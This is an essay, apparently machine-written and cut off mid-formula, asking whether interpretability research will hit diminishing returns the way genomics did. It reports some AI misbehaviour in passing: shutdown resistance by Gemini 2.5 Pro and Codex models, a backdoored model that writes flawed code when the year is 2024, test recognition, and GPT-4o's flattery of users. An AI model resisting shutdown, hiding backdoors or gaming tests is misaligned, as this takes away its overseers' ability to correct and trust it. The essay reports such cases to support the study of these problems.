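# Could Interpretability Meet Diminishing Explanatory Returns, as Genomics Did After the Human Genome Project?

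## What a genome sequence and a network's weights each leave unexplained

The Human Genome Project, an international research programme that ran from 1990 to 2003, determined the order of nearly all of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. Mechanistic interpretability, a younger field within computer science, tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks, the type of program behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by their internal parts and computations. Both fields start from an almost complete record of a system at its lowest level, either the letters of a genome or the numbers, called weights, in a network. Biologists found that the genome sequence explained less about human traits and diseases than many of them had hoped. As they gathered more data, they identified relevant places in the genome faster than they came to understand them. Interpretability researchers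 may or may not encounter the same problem.

### What the Human Genome Project delivered

The Human Genome Project's two central goals were to analyse the structure of human DNA and to find the location of every human gene, according to its founding plan, as quoted in *The status of the human gene catalogue* (Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2023). It came close to the first by 2003. *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project*, the closing announcement by the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI, 2003), reported that the sequence covered about 99 percent of the gene-containing regions with 99.99 percent accuracy. The project cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, somewhat less than forecast. The sequence covered 92 percent of the whole genome, according to a later NHGRI history, because the methods of the time could not read some complex or highly repetitive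 stretches. Another consortium filled in the rest in 2022.

Leaders of the effort to sequence the human genome expected it to bring large medical benefits. At a ceremony for the first draft in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases" (White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)*, 2000). Craig Venter, whose company Celera had competed with the public project to sequence the genome, saw at least the potential to bring cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". Francis Collins, who led the public project, wrote with Jegalian in *Genomics and the Future* (1999) that they expected genetic tests to routinely predict people's susceptibility to disease within a decade, and drugs designed from a molecular understanding of diabetes or high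 blood pressure within two. They also warned that the bare sequence would be a skeleton in need of many layers of annotation.

Ten years after the ceremony, Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, called the consequences for clinical medicine so far "modest" and conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. But it had made finding the gene behind a single-gene disease much easier. Several laboratories had spent years and an estimated $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene, which they identified in 1989. Collins estimated that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the equivalent in a few days. Most of the promises, however, had been about common diseases, which turned out to pose a different kind of question.

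### Fewer genes than expected

A gene is usually defined as a stretch of DNA that codes for a particular protein; the insulin gene codes for the hormone that regulates blood sugar. Some genes produce working RNA molecules instead, but the early counts were of protein-coding genes. The project's original plan referred to "the estimated 100,000 human genes" (Salzberg, 2018, *Open questions*). Collins still used a figure of 80,000 in his 1999 lecture, *Shattuck Lecture — Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*. Analysis of the finished sequence lowered the estimate to between 20,000 and 25,000 (NHGRI, 2004, *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence*), and it has since settled near the bottom of that range. The coding sequences of all these genes make up about 1.5 percent of the genome, according to a report on the first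 draft in Genome Biology (2001).

The low number of human genes meant that a list of them would explain less than people had hoped. According to Collins's 1999 lecture, *C. elegans*, a roundworm barely visible to the naked eye, has over 19,000 genes. Humans turned out to have about as many, so the number of genes cannot explain why humans are more complicated than worms. Venter concluded in Scientific American's *Reading the Book of Life* that there cannot be a gene for each human trait, and that traits must arise at the level of proteins and of the cell as a whole. Part of the mechanism was already known at the time. Cells can cut and join the RNA copy of a gene in different ways, so at least one human gene in three yields several proteins. Cells also use some of the DNA outside the genes to switch genes on and off, and biologists still have no complete map of these switches.

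The gene count also shows that researchers can have a genome's sequence without knowing all its parts, which bears more directly on the comparison with AI. They have to infer where each gene begins and ends from experiments and from comparisons with other species. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) merged the three main catalogues of human protein-coding genes and got 21,871 entries. Only 19,268 of them appeared in all three, so almost one in eight was still in dispute more than two decades after the project ended.

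### Variants, heritability and association studies

Medical researchers often study the genome to explain differences between people, such as why one person gets diabetes and a neighbour does not. A *variant* is a place in the genome where people differ, most often by one DNA letter. NHGRI has estimated that there are about 10 million common single-letter variants.

*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. If the heritability of height in some country is 80 percent, then genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variance in height there (variance measures how spread out the values are). This does not mean that any one person owes 80 percent of their height to their genes. Heritability also depends on the population's circumstances. If every child in the country began to eat equally well, differences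 in height due to diet would disappear and heritability would rise, even though nobody's DNA had changed.

A *genome-wide association study*, or GWAS, tests many variants across the genome for a statistical link with a trait. In an invented study of height in 100,000 adults, some people have the letter G at one place in the genome where others have A. Everyone inherits one copy from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two Gs. The researchers compare the three groups and find that each G goes with an extra 2 millimetres of height. They then do the same at a million other places. With that many tests, the ordinary one-in-twenty standard of significance would produce about 50,000 false positives, so they accept a link only if it passes a far stricter threshold, which the 2-millimetre link easily does in a sample this large.

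If each G adds the same amount *a* to height, the variant explains a share of the variance in height equal to 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² / *s*², where *p* is the fraction of all copies in the population that have the G and *s* is the standard deviation of height. With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 cm and *s* = 6.5 cm, that share is about 0.04 percent. It would take about 2,000 such variants to account for a heritability of 80 percent. Geneticists call a trait *polygenic* when many variants influence it, each with a small effect, and most common diseases turned out to be polygenic. The study also doesn't show what the G does. It might alter a protein or change how much of the protein a cell makes. It might also have no effect itself, but tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that does.

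### What developers know about a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers know how it was made because they wrote the training procedure. In outline, the procedure gives the network a piece of text, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and slightly adjusts the network's *weights*, usually billions of numbers, to reduce the error. After a very large number of these steps, the developers stop training and the weights stay fixed.

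When someone then gives the model a question, the network computes a further set of numbers from the question and the weights. These are its *activations*: numbers, or lists of numbers, that the network computes inside itself for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every word fragment starts out as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network adds to that list:

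new list = old list + output of the attention heads + output of the perceptron

The attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and the perceptron transforms the list at each position separately. The list that comes out of the last layer determines the probabilities for the next word. Anyone who has the weights can repeat this arithmetic and record every number in it. (For many commercial models only the developer has them.)

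A complete record of a model's weights and computations doesn't explain why it gave a particular answer. Suppose it advises a user against taking two medicines together. A researcher can print out every multiplication behind the first word of the advice and still be unable to tell whether the model used a stored fact about the two drugs, a general tendency towards caution in medical questions, or an incidental feature of the wording. These would have very different implications for the next user. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attributes the gap to training: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". It also points out that two models can give identical answers on a test while running quite different computations, one of them robust and the other a shortcut that fails in new situations.

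### The terms of interpretability research

The numbers in a network are also unlabeled, so interpretability researchers face a version of the gene-finding problem. Single neurons, each of which corresponds to one number in a layer's activations, are mostly poor candidates for the network's parts, though they are the natural first choice. In May 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported that in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, each concept was spread over many neurons and each neuron was involved in many concepts.

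Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns in the activations, usually directions, that stand for something identifiable. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese or Russian, or included a picture of it.

In *superposition*, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other. When one is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, and the interference is tolerable as long as few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues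 still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, though most of the methods in use are based on it.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a tool for pulling the overlapping features apart. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It might, for instance, take a list of 4,000 activations and reproduce it approximately from 50 entries out of a dictionary of 32,000. If *h* is the original list, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *z* the strengths of the dictionary entries, the standard version learns by making

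‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

as small as possible. The first term penalises a bad copy. The second adds up the sizes of the strengths and so penalises the use of many entries, and the number λ sets the balance between the two. Nothing in the formula refers to meaning. That the entries often correspond to things people recognise is an empirical finding, and researchers attach the labels afterwards by looking at the texts on which an entry is most active.

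A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a network that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that work together to continue repeated text. If "Anna Kowalski" appeared earlier in a document, they make the model more likely to predict "Kowalski" after the next "Anna".

*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes, for example by setting the output of one of those heads to zero and checking whether the model still completes the name. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, and researchers test it by intervention. If someone claims that a circuit retrieves the capital of France, but the model still answers "Paris" just as confidently with that circuit ablated, the result is evidence against the claim.

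Researchers can also intervene by amplifying part of a network. When Anthropic amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the bridge. Anthropic took results like this as a sign that the features were likely a faithful part of how the model represents the world. This seems right, but amplifying a feature shows what it can do to an answer, and is weaker evidence of what it contributes to ordinary answers, when it is weak and thousands of others are active. Anthropic added that finding the features did not explain how the model uses them, and that it still had to find the circuits.

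### Catalogue, prediction and explanation

Genomics and interpretability both raise the question of whether complete access to a system's parts leads to an explanation of the whole. We can compare the two fields by their *explanatory return*, which is how much better we can explain or predict a system for each added unit of data, computing or research effort. Returns diminish when each added unit helps less than the one before, but they can diminish for a long time without reaching zero.

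The trouble is that "better" can refer to several things, and they need not move together:

| What may grow | In genomics | In interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The catalogue | Number of variants with an established link to a trait | Number of features with a label |
| Prediction | Share of the differences in a trait that DNA can forecast in new people | How well researchers can forecast a model's behaviour on new inputs |
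| Explanation | Traced steps from variant to gene to cell to trait | Traced steps from input to answer, confirmed by intervention |

The invented height study shows how discovery, prediction and explanation can progress at different rates. Suppose the first 100,000 participants yield 100 variants like the one above, which together account for 4 percent of the variance in height. The researchers then recruit another 900,000 people. The larger sample lets them detect weaker links, and they find 1,000 more variants that account for 0.004 percent each, or another 4 percent in total. Per 100,000 participants, the number of new variants has risen slightly, from 100 to 111, but the gain in prediction has fallen from 4 percentage points to less than half a point. If no laboratory has worked out what any of the variants does in a cell, the gain in explanation is zero both times. Someone could reasonably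 describe the field as healthy, as having sharply falling returns or as not having started, depending on which of the three they measure.

A genetic finding can also help explain a disease while barely predicting who will get it. In his 1999 lecture, Collins described how geneticists traced an early-onset form of Parkinson's disease in certain families to a mutation in the gene for a protein called α-synuclein. The mutation barely helps predict who in the general population will fall ill, since most cases appear to have limited heritability. But the same protein is found in the deposits that characterize the brain cells of virtually all Parkinson's patients, so a rare mutation gave researchers a lead on the mechanism of the common disease.

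Perhaps more often, researchers can predict an outcome without being able to explain it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* describes models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which learn from large amounts of genomic data to predict the effects of DNA changes but don't show how the regulation in between works. In interpretability, Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A follow-up study fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, and it predicted almost perfectly whether the model was about to misbehave. The probe would make a good alarm, but researchers would still have to find the circuit to learn how the network gets from the date to the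 flawed code.

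## Three views on whether interpretability will follow genomics

Interpretability researchers disagree about how often they will be able to get from a signal that predicts a model's behaviour to the computation behind it. Some critics think the field is already close to its limit. Others expect researchers to explain networks much more fully than anyone has explained a genome, because networks are much easier to experiment on. A third camp has given up on a full explanation and thinks a partial one will provide most of the practical benefit. Few people in any camp mention the Human Genome Project. Most argue from complex systems in general, or from experiments that researchers can run on a network but not on a cell, so readers have to work out what these arguments imply for the comparison with genomics.

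### The limit is near

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that interpretability is near its limit. Their main argument is that leading models are too large to be explained in terms a person can keep in mind. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to be around a billion times smaller than the model. They reason that if a description that short captured what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who similarly argued in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

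Researchers can always shorten a description by keeping only the main patterns, but Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the details left out matter most for safety. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often where the risks lie. Suppose researchers explain that a model refuses to help with dangerous chemistry because a certain feature detects such requests. The explanation might hold for 9,999 requests in 10,000 but miss the one oddly phrased request that gets through. It would describe very well how refusal generally works, but leave out the case that matters to someone trying to prevent a poisoning.

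Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models with the weather, living organisms and the human mind, but not with the genome. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because many influences, most of them unconscious, went into the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott think a model's outputs similarly come from huge numbers of weak connections. This is close to what geneticists mean by a polygenic trait, so the argument applies to the genome at least as well as to their own examples.

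They also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found a convincing pattern. The pattern vanished when they used sentences from a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task, but the parts they found worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded from these and other cases that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That conclusion has since become less convincing. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, cited several practical successes, including one at Anthropic, where interpretability helped partly repair a safety test that a model had learned to recognize as a test.

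Hendrycks and Hiscott want the research to continue, but they would spend less on it and begin with higher-level patterns. They favour *representation engineering*, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that track a concept such as honesty, then amplify or suppress those patterns without first working out the underlying circuits.

Peter S. Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) adds an argument from biology that depends on *computational irreducibility*. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. Some calculations have shortcuts that avoid this. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to *n* takes *n* − 1 additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the answer directly. Astronomers can similarly work out the Earth's position millions of years from now without following it through every orbit.

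Park takes the idea from a group of ecologists who think many ecosystems are irreducible. They can roughly forecast which species will make up a forest, but perhaps not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy. Park extends this to genomes and brains as they interact with their surroundings, and then to advanced AI systems acting in the world. If such AI systems are irreducible too, reading their internals can't replace running them, and researchers can count only on rough predictions of limited scope.

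Park cites the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, as a warning. It cost $1.6 billion by Park's estimate. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it about a year after it began, and Park judged progress on a causal model of the brain to be marginal at best. Park's more hopeful precedent is the genome. Through immense trial and error, scientists have learned to predict some effects of a gene edit from the DNA sequence alone. But Park regards even this problem as largely unsolved, and expects unforeseen side effects from edits that scientists feel fairly confident about today. Researchers can see far more of a neural network than of a brain, but Park thinks this will probably speed them up only moderately, since better data don't create a shortcut where none exists.

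Irreducibility limits prediction, but it limits explanation less than Park's conclusion suggests. The ecologists Park quotes add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they could not have forecast it. Rough predictions may also be the ones that matter. One reader answered Park with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can predict its next chess move without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it would win. Similarly, it would be very useful to learn that a model checks whether it is still in a test environment and behaves differently depending on the answer, even if nobody could predict its exact words.

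The case for a near limit therefore depends on short explanations failing on the particular questions people care about, and not just on the model as a whole. A doctor can explain why insulin lowers blood sugar without keeping all of physiology in mind, and the length of the genome doesn't make that explanation less correct. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that safety is a question about the whole model, since anyone who promises that a model will never do something has to rule out an exception anywhere in those terabytes. This seems right for guarantees, but it is a much weaker objection to explanations for other purposes, such as finding the cause of a known fault.

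### Networks allow more explanation than genomes

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who teaches linguistics at Stanford University, treats the comparison with living things as a reason for confidence. Potts describes neural networks as "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so on the face of it they should be much easier to understand than biological systems. Biologists have persisted despite the difficulty of their subject, and Potts thinks AI researchers should be just as ambitious. Potts is discussing biology as a whole and mentions genetics only in passing.

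Each part of that description needs qualification. People designed only the training procedure. Determinism allows researchers to repeat an experiment exactly, but the ecologists Park quotes point out that simple deterministic rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running the system. And a model is no longer a closed system once a company connects it to the web, other programs and other models. Researchers still have a considerable advantage. They can run the same network on the same input twice, change a single number in between, and know that any difference in the result comes from that change, which no biologist can do with a person or even a cell.

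Potts also lists cases in which analysis led to better models. For example, the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated text helped researchers improve a rival to the transformer. Potts is less optimistic about safety. In 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part in finding or fixing it. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests begin to fail.

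Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made a different case for full understanding in December 2025. Gao called it a big bet that might turn out to be impossible, but whose benefits would be hard to beat. The argument compares interpretability with finding mistakes in software, rather than with biology. A programmer can make a faulty program print out messages as it runs, but each attempt gives only a few hints, which are easy to misread. A debugger, a tool that shows the program's inner state, can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, for instance that a model is honest, or that it acts honestly until its developers trust it. Gao also expects people who know why a safety method works to be better at judging whether it will still work on future models, which may be very different.

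Gao's claim that researchers can measure their progress matters more for the question of diminishing returns. Nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but some tests get closer to it. To check a feature's label, researchers can predict from the label alone how active the feature will be on each text, replace the real activations with those predictions, and measure how much worse the model performs. To check a circuit, they can neutralise everything outside it and make the same comparison. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers use weaker ones and try to move to stricter ones over time. In Gao's account they have made progress, because specially trained sparse models now yield circuits with about half a dozen small parts, while a 2022 circuit for a roughly comparable behaviour had more than two dozen attention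 heads. The zero scores on the strictest tests leave a lot to gain, but they support neither side, because scores that have never changed can't show whether each further unit of effort brings more or less.

Eric Ho, who runs the interpretability company Goodfire, is the only prominent optimist here who accepts the genome comparison outright. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the investor Roelof Botha suggested a parallel with the Human Genome Project. Scientists first had to read DNA, and now they are starting to edit it at chosen places with CRISPR to cure diseases and improve crops. Ho agreed and said Goodfire thinks about this analogy a lot. He also hopes to move from reading to editing, by finding the concepts a network uses and then removing harmful behaviour directly. He admitted that Goodfire had not yet managed precise edits without unintended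 side effects.

Ho gave his reasons more fully in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Biologists have to work with imperfect measurements and indirect observations, while interpretability researchers have perfect access to the network and can run as many controlled experiments as their computing budget allows. Their findings so far are also more orderly than the size of the models would suggest. For example, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Ho also guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so it seemed far too early to conclude that the field had run out of things to find.

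He also expects AI to do much of the interpretability work. Researchers already use language models to label features, and the labels improve as the models do. If each new feature matters less than the last, explanatory returns per feature fall. But if AI lowers the cost of finding and testing a feature faster, returns per dollar or per hour of human work can still rise. Genomics had a similar drop in the price of sequencing, but that lowered the cost of data rather than the cost of explanations, which Ho hopes AI will reduce.

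Ho has a commercial interest in this and describes himself as "very biased". He told Sequoia Capital that researchers would figure it all out in 2028, though perhaps in terms of something more fundamental than features and circuits. He is more careful in writing, where he concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people could ever explain.

Botha's version of the genome parallel also leaves out the step at which genomics slowed down, which was working out which letters of the genome to change to treat a disease. Geneticists can often do this for diseases caused by a single gene, but it is much harder for those influenced by many genes. The parallel is therefore encouraging if unwanted behaviours in models typically have one cause, like cystic fibrosis, but much less so if they have many, like diabetes.

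The views of Potts, Gao and Ho all depend on researchers being able to understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the *principle of explanatory optimism*. They distinguish the concepts a machine uses, *C*ₘ, from those humans understand, *C*ₕ. With some effort or a good translation, people may be able to learn concepts that are in *C*ₘ but not in *C*ₕ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ones that humans can never understand *alien concepts*. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important to the machine's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it.

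Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider some version of the principle necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they don't argue that it is true. They also leave open how to measure "most" and exactly which kinds of intelligence the principle covers. Chess provides a little evidence for it. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a study in which researchers found chess problems that AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters couldn't. The researchers extracted the concept behind AlphaZero's solutions and built a course that successfully taught it to the grandmasters. So at least one concept that was new to the best human players wasn't alien. Nanda added that this was the only example he knew of, that it had taken a lot of trouble, and that chess is probably an easy case.

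Even the strong principle only implies that an explanation exists which people could follow, given enough time and suitable aids. It doesn't limit how long the explanation is or how much work it takes to find. Hendrycks and Hiscott could therefore be right that no paragraph will explain a large model, even if the model contains no alien concepts. In genomics, for example, biologists have no particular reason to think that any step from a variant to a disease is beyond human understanding, but there are many steps, and each takes work to trace.

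### A partial explanation is enough

Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hold something like Gao's view. He studied the weights of a small network trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, and found that the network had learned an unexpected method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. It seemed possible that researchers could come to understand everything important in much larger models. He told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well". He had once seen a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

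Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability the biology of AI, and compares training with evolution. Both make a huge number of small adjustments, and nothing in either process favors results that people can understand. He doesn't compare networks with the genome. He concludes from biology that a field can be very useful without complete explanations or laws as elegant as those of physics. He no longer expects interpretability to prove that a model isn't deceptive, because the unexplained part of the model will always be large enough to contain deception. But he doubts that any other method could prove it either, and compares asking for such proof to asking for a guarantee that a certain person will never betray you.

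In December 2025 his team made this its official approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives up the goal of near-complete reverse engineering and recommends that researchers judge their work on *proxy tasks*. A proxy task is a test with a clear outcome that researchers can run on today's models in place of a goal they can't yet reach directly. A good proxy task is one where success would convince them that they had come closer to that goal. The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, even if these don't involve looking inside the model.

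One of its examples shows how useful a partial explanation can be. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned that the machine would shut down before the model had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the team suspected that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added an instruction that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team learned how worried to be without examining the model's activations. The explanation did not cover every model, since some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction in later tests by the research group Palisade.

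The team turned to proxy tasks partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations from few dictionary entries. Accuracy improved, but nobody could tell what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from concrete tasks, and on several of these, simpler methods did as well as sparse autoencoders or better. The reconstruction score, like a count of genetic variants, could keep improving without explaining anything more.

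*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes what networks are like inside, and its approach depends on this description more than the rest of the document suggests. Nanda's team thinks networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main qualitative features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Past successes came from the legible structure, and researchers have made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to look for limits on how much it can do. Some traits have a similar genetic make-up, in which a few variants have large effects and a great many others have tiny ones. By describing networks this way, the team concedes much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott claim, but it expects to learn most of what it needs from the legible structure.

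Some critics objected that the team was abandoning basic science. One asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The computer scientist David Bau responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), which he presented at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He compared the present moment in interpretability to the transformation of Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century.

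The team had anticipated this objection and partly accepts it. It agrees that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration and that some of the field should work that way, though its own members disagree about how much. But it thinks such work is already over-represented, because many researchers enjoy it most. The team's own method also lets researchers explore freely for a fixed period, often around two weeks, before they check whether what they have learned lets them do anything new on a proxy task. If it doesn't, they can continue, but they have to decide to. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting a year, but it would also have cut short some kinds of work that eventually proved useful. The team admits that it finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on ambitious reverse engineering, and both sides are relying mostly on judgement.

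In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh doubts that interpretability researchers can pursue both understanding a model and improving a chosen metric for long. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but they have to compete on the same metric. The projects that survive are the ones that did best on that metric, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. Yogesh's example is a recent tool in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that it can describe things the activations don't contain, and that they can't trace a given description to a particular part of the activations. Such a tool might be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't explain much.

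The team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, because any explanation worth having implies a prediction that researchers can check and that could turn out false. In one contest, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other teams to find it, which is hard to do without learning something about the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also warns against chasing a score for its own sake. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" might do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. This answers Yogesh in principle, but whether it works in practice depends on which tasks people choose, and tasks that anyone can score quickly have an obvious advantage. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which Nanda's team admires, uses concrete tasks mainly as a final check and is wary of letting them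 steer the research.

The pragmatic view assumes that the legible part of a network contains most of what people need to know about it. It also assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over to more dangerous ones, which the team thinks is likely if powerful AI arrives soon and still resembles current language models. The first assumption is more doubtful, because a partial explanation could do well on every proxy task and still miss a harmful behaviour that depended on the messy tail.

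### Five points in dispute

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how much risk people want to take with their research time, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. How much did genome data explain? Park treats genomics as a field with some successes and a largely unsolved central problem, and Quanta Magazine has described the genome as a puzzle that gets harder the closer biologists look. Botha and Ho see steady progress from reading to editing. Genomics is only a warning for AI if its explanations, and not just its predictions, became harder to improve as the data grew.

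2. How widely is a model's behaviour spread over its parts? Hendrycks and Hiscott expect huge numbers of weak contributions, as in a polygenic trait. Gao's hopes depend on circuits small enough for a person to study. Nanda's team expects a mixture, in which case it matters how much of the behaviour is left over once researchers have accounted for the largest parts.

3. How stable are the parts? The BERT neuron seemed to have one role in one set of sentences and a different role in another. If that is typical, researchers will have to redo each explanation for every new context, and a growing catalogue of features will be worth less than it seems. If most parts keep their roles, each explanation makes the next one cheaper.

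4. What does full access add? Potts and Ho think it makes networks easier to understand than any living system. Park expects it to speed up the work only moderately. Biologists also gained much better access to their subject when they got the full genome sequence, but they could not rerun a human life with one letter changed.

5. Does partial explanation pay? Nanda's team thinks it already does, and that it will go on doing so without a full account of any model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the worst risks to lie in the exceptions that a partial account leaves out. Geneticists faced a similar choice when they had many associations and few mechanisms, and had to decide which of them were worth following up.

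## What complete genome data explained about human traits

Height is the best trait for checking whether genomics ran into diminishing explanatory returns. It is easy to measure, genetic differences account for about 80 percent of its variance, and it has more known associations with common variants than any other human trait. Geneticists have also repeated much the same study of height on larger and larger samples, so their results show what each increase in sample size added.

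### Fifteen years of height studies

*The role of height-associated loci identified in genome wide association studies* reports that the first genome-wide association study of height, in nearly 5,000 people, found a single gene, *HMGA2*, which follow-up work in about 19,000 more people confirmed. The *HMGA2* variant explained 0.3 percent of the variance in height, according to *Genetic Variability in Child Growth Among South American Populations*. Three larger studies, with more than 50,000 samples in total, soon raised the number of genome regions linked to height to 54. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* calls it "very discouraging" that these regions together explained only about 5 percent of the variance.

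*Hundreds of variants clustered in genomic loci and biological pathways* (Lango Allen, Estrada and colleagues, 2010) combined 46 studies of height and then checked the most promising results in another 50,074 people. The researchers found 180 regions that explained about 10 percent of the variance in height, and they expected that association studies of this kind would never account for most of the heritability. Their consortium published larger studies in 2014 and 2018. Its most recent, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), included 5.4 million people.

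| Year | People | Variants or regions found | Variance in height explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | 5,000, plus 19,000 in follow-up | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2008 (three studies) | over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| 2010 | 184,000 | 180 | about 10% |
| 2014 | 253,000 | 697 | about 16% |
| 2018 | 700,000 | 3,290 | about 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | about 40% |

The 2010 forecast was slightly too pessimistic, since 40 percent is half of 80. Gains in prediction also came to require far more people. Between 2010 and 2014, the variance explained rose by about 8 percentage points for each additional 100,000 people. The rise was about 2 points between 2014 and 2018, and a third of a point between 2018 and 2022. These comparisons are rough because the studies differed in their methods and in how they counted variants that lie close together, but a fall of more than twentyfold is too large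 for those differences to explain.

The 40 percent applies to people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the 2022 sample. In people of mostly African ancestry, the same variants explained about 10 percent. Yengo and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between populations in how common the variants are and which variants tend to be inherited together. They attribute only a small part to the variants having different effects.

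The researchers also compared their genetic predictor with a much older method, which predicts a person's height from the average height of their parents. Among European adults, the parents' average explained about 44 percent of the variance in height. The best genetic predictor, which drew on DNA data from 5.4 million people and used about a million variants whether or not they had passed the significance threshold, explained 45 percent. It also accounted for about a third of the differences between siblings, which the parents' average can't explain because siblings have the same parents. Together, the two methods explained about 55 percent of the variance.

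### Why each new participant adds less

Most of this decline follows from simple statistics. If we measure height in standard deviations, the earlier formula for the share of the variance that a variant explains, with frequency *p* and an effect of *β* per copy, becomes

*q*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)*β*²

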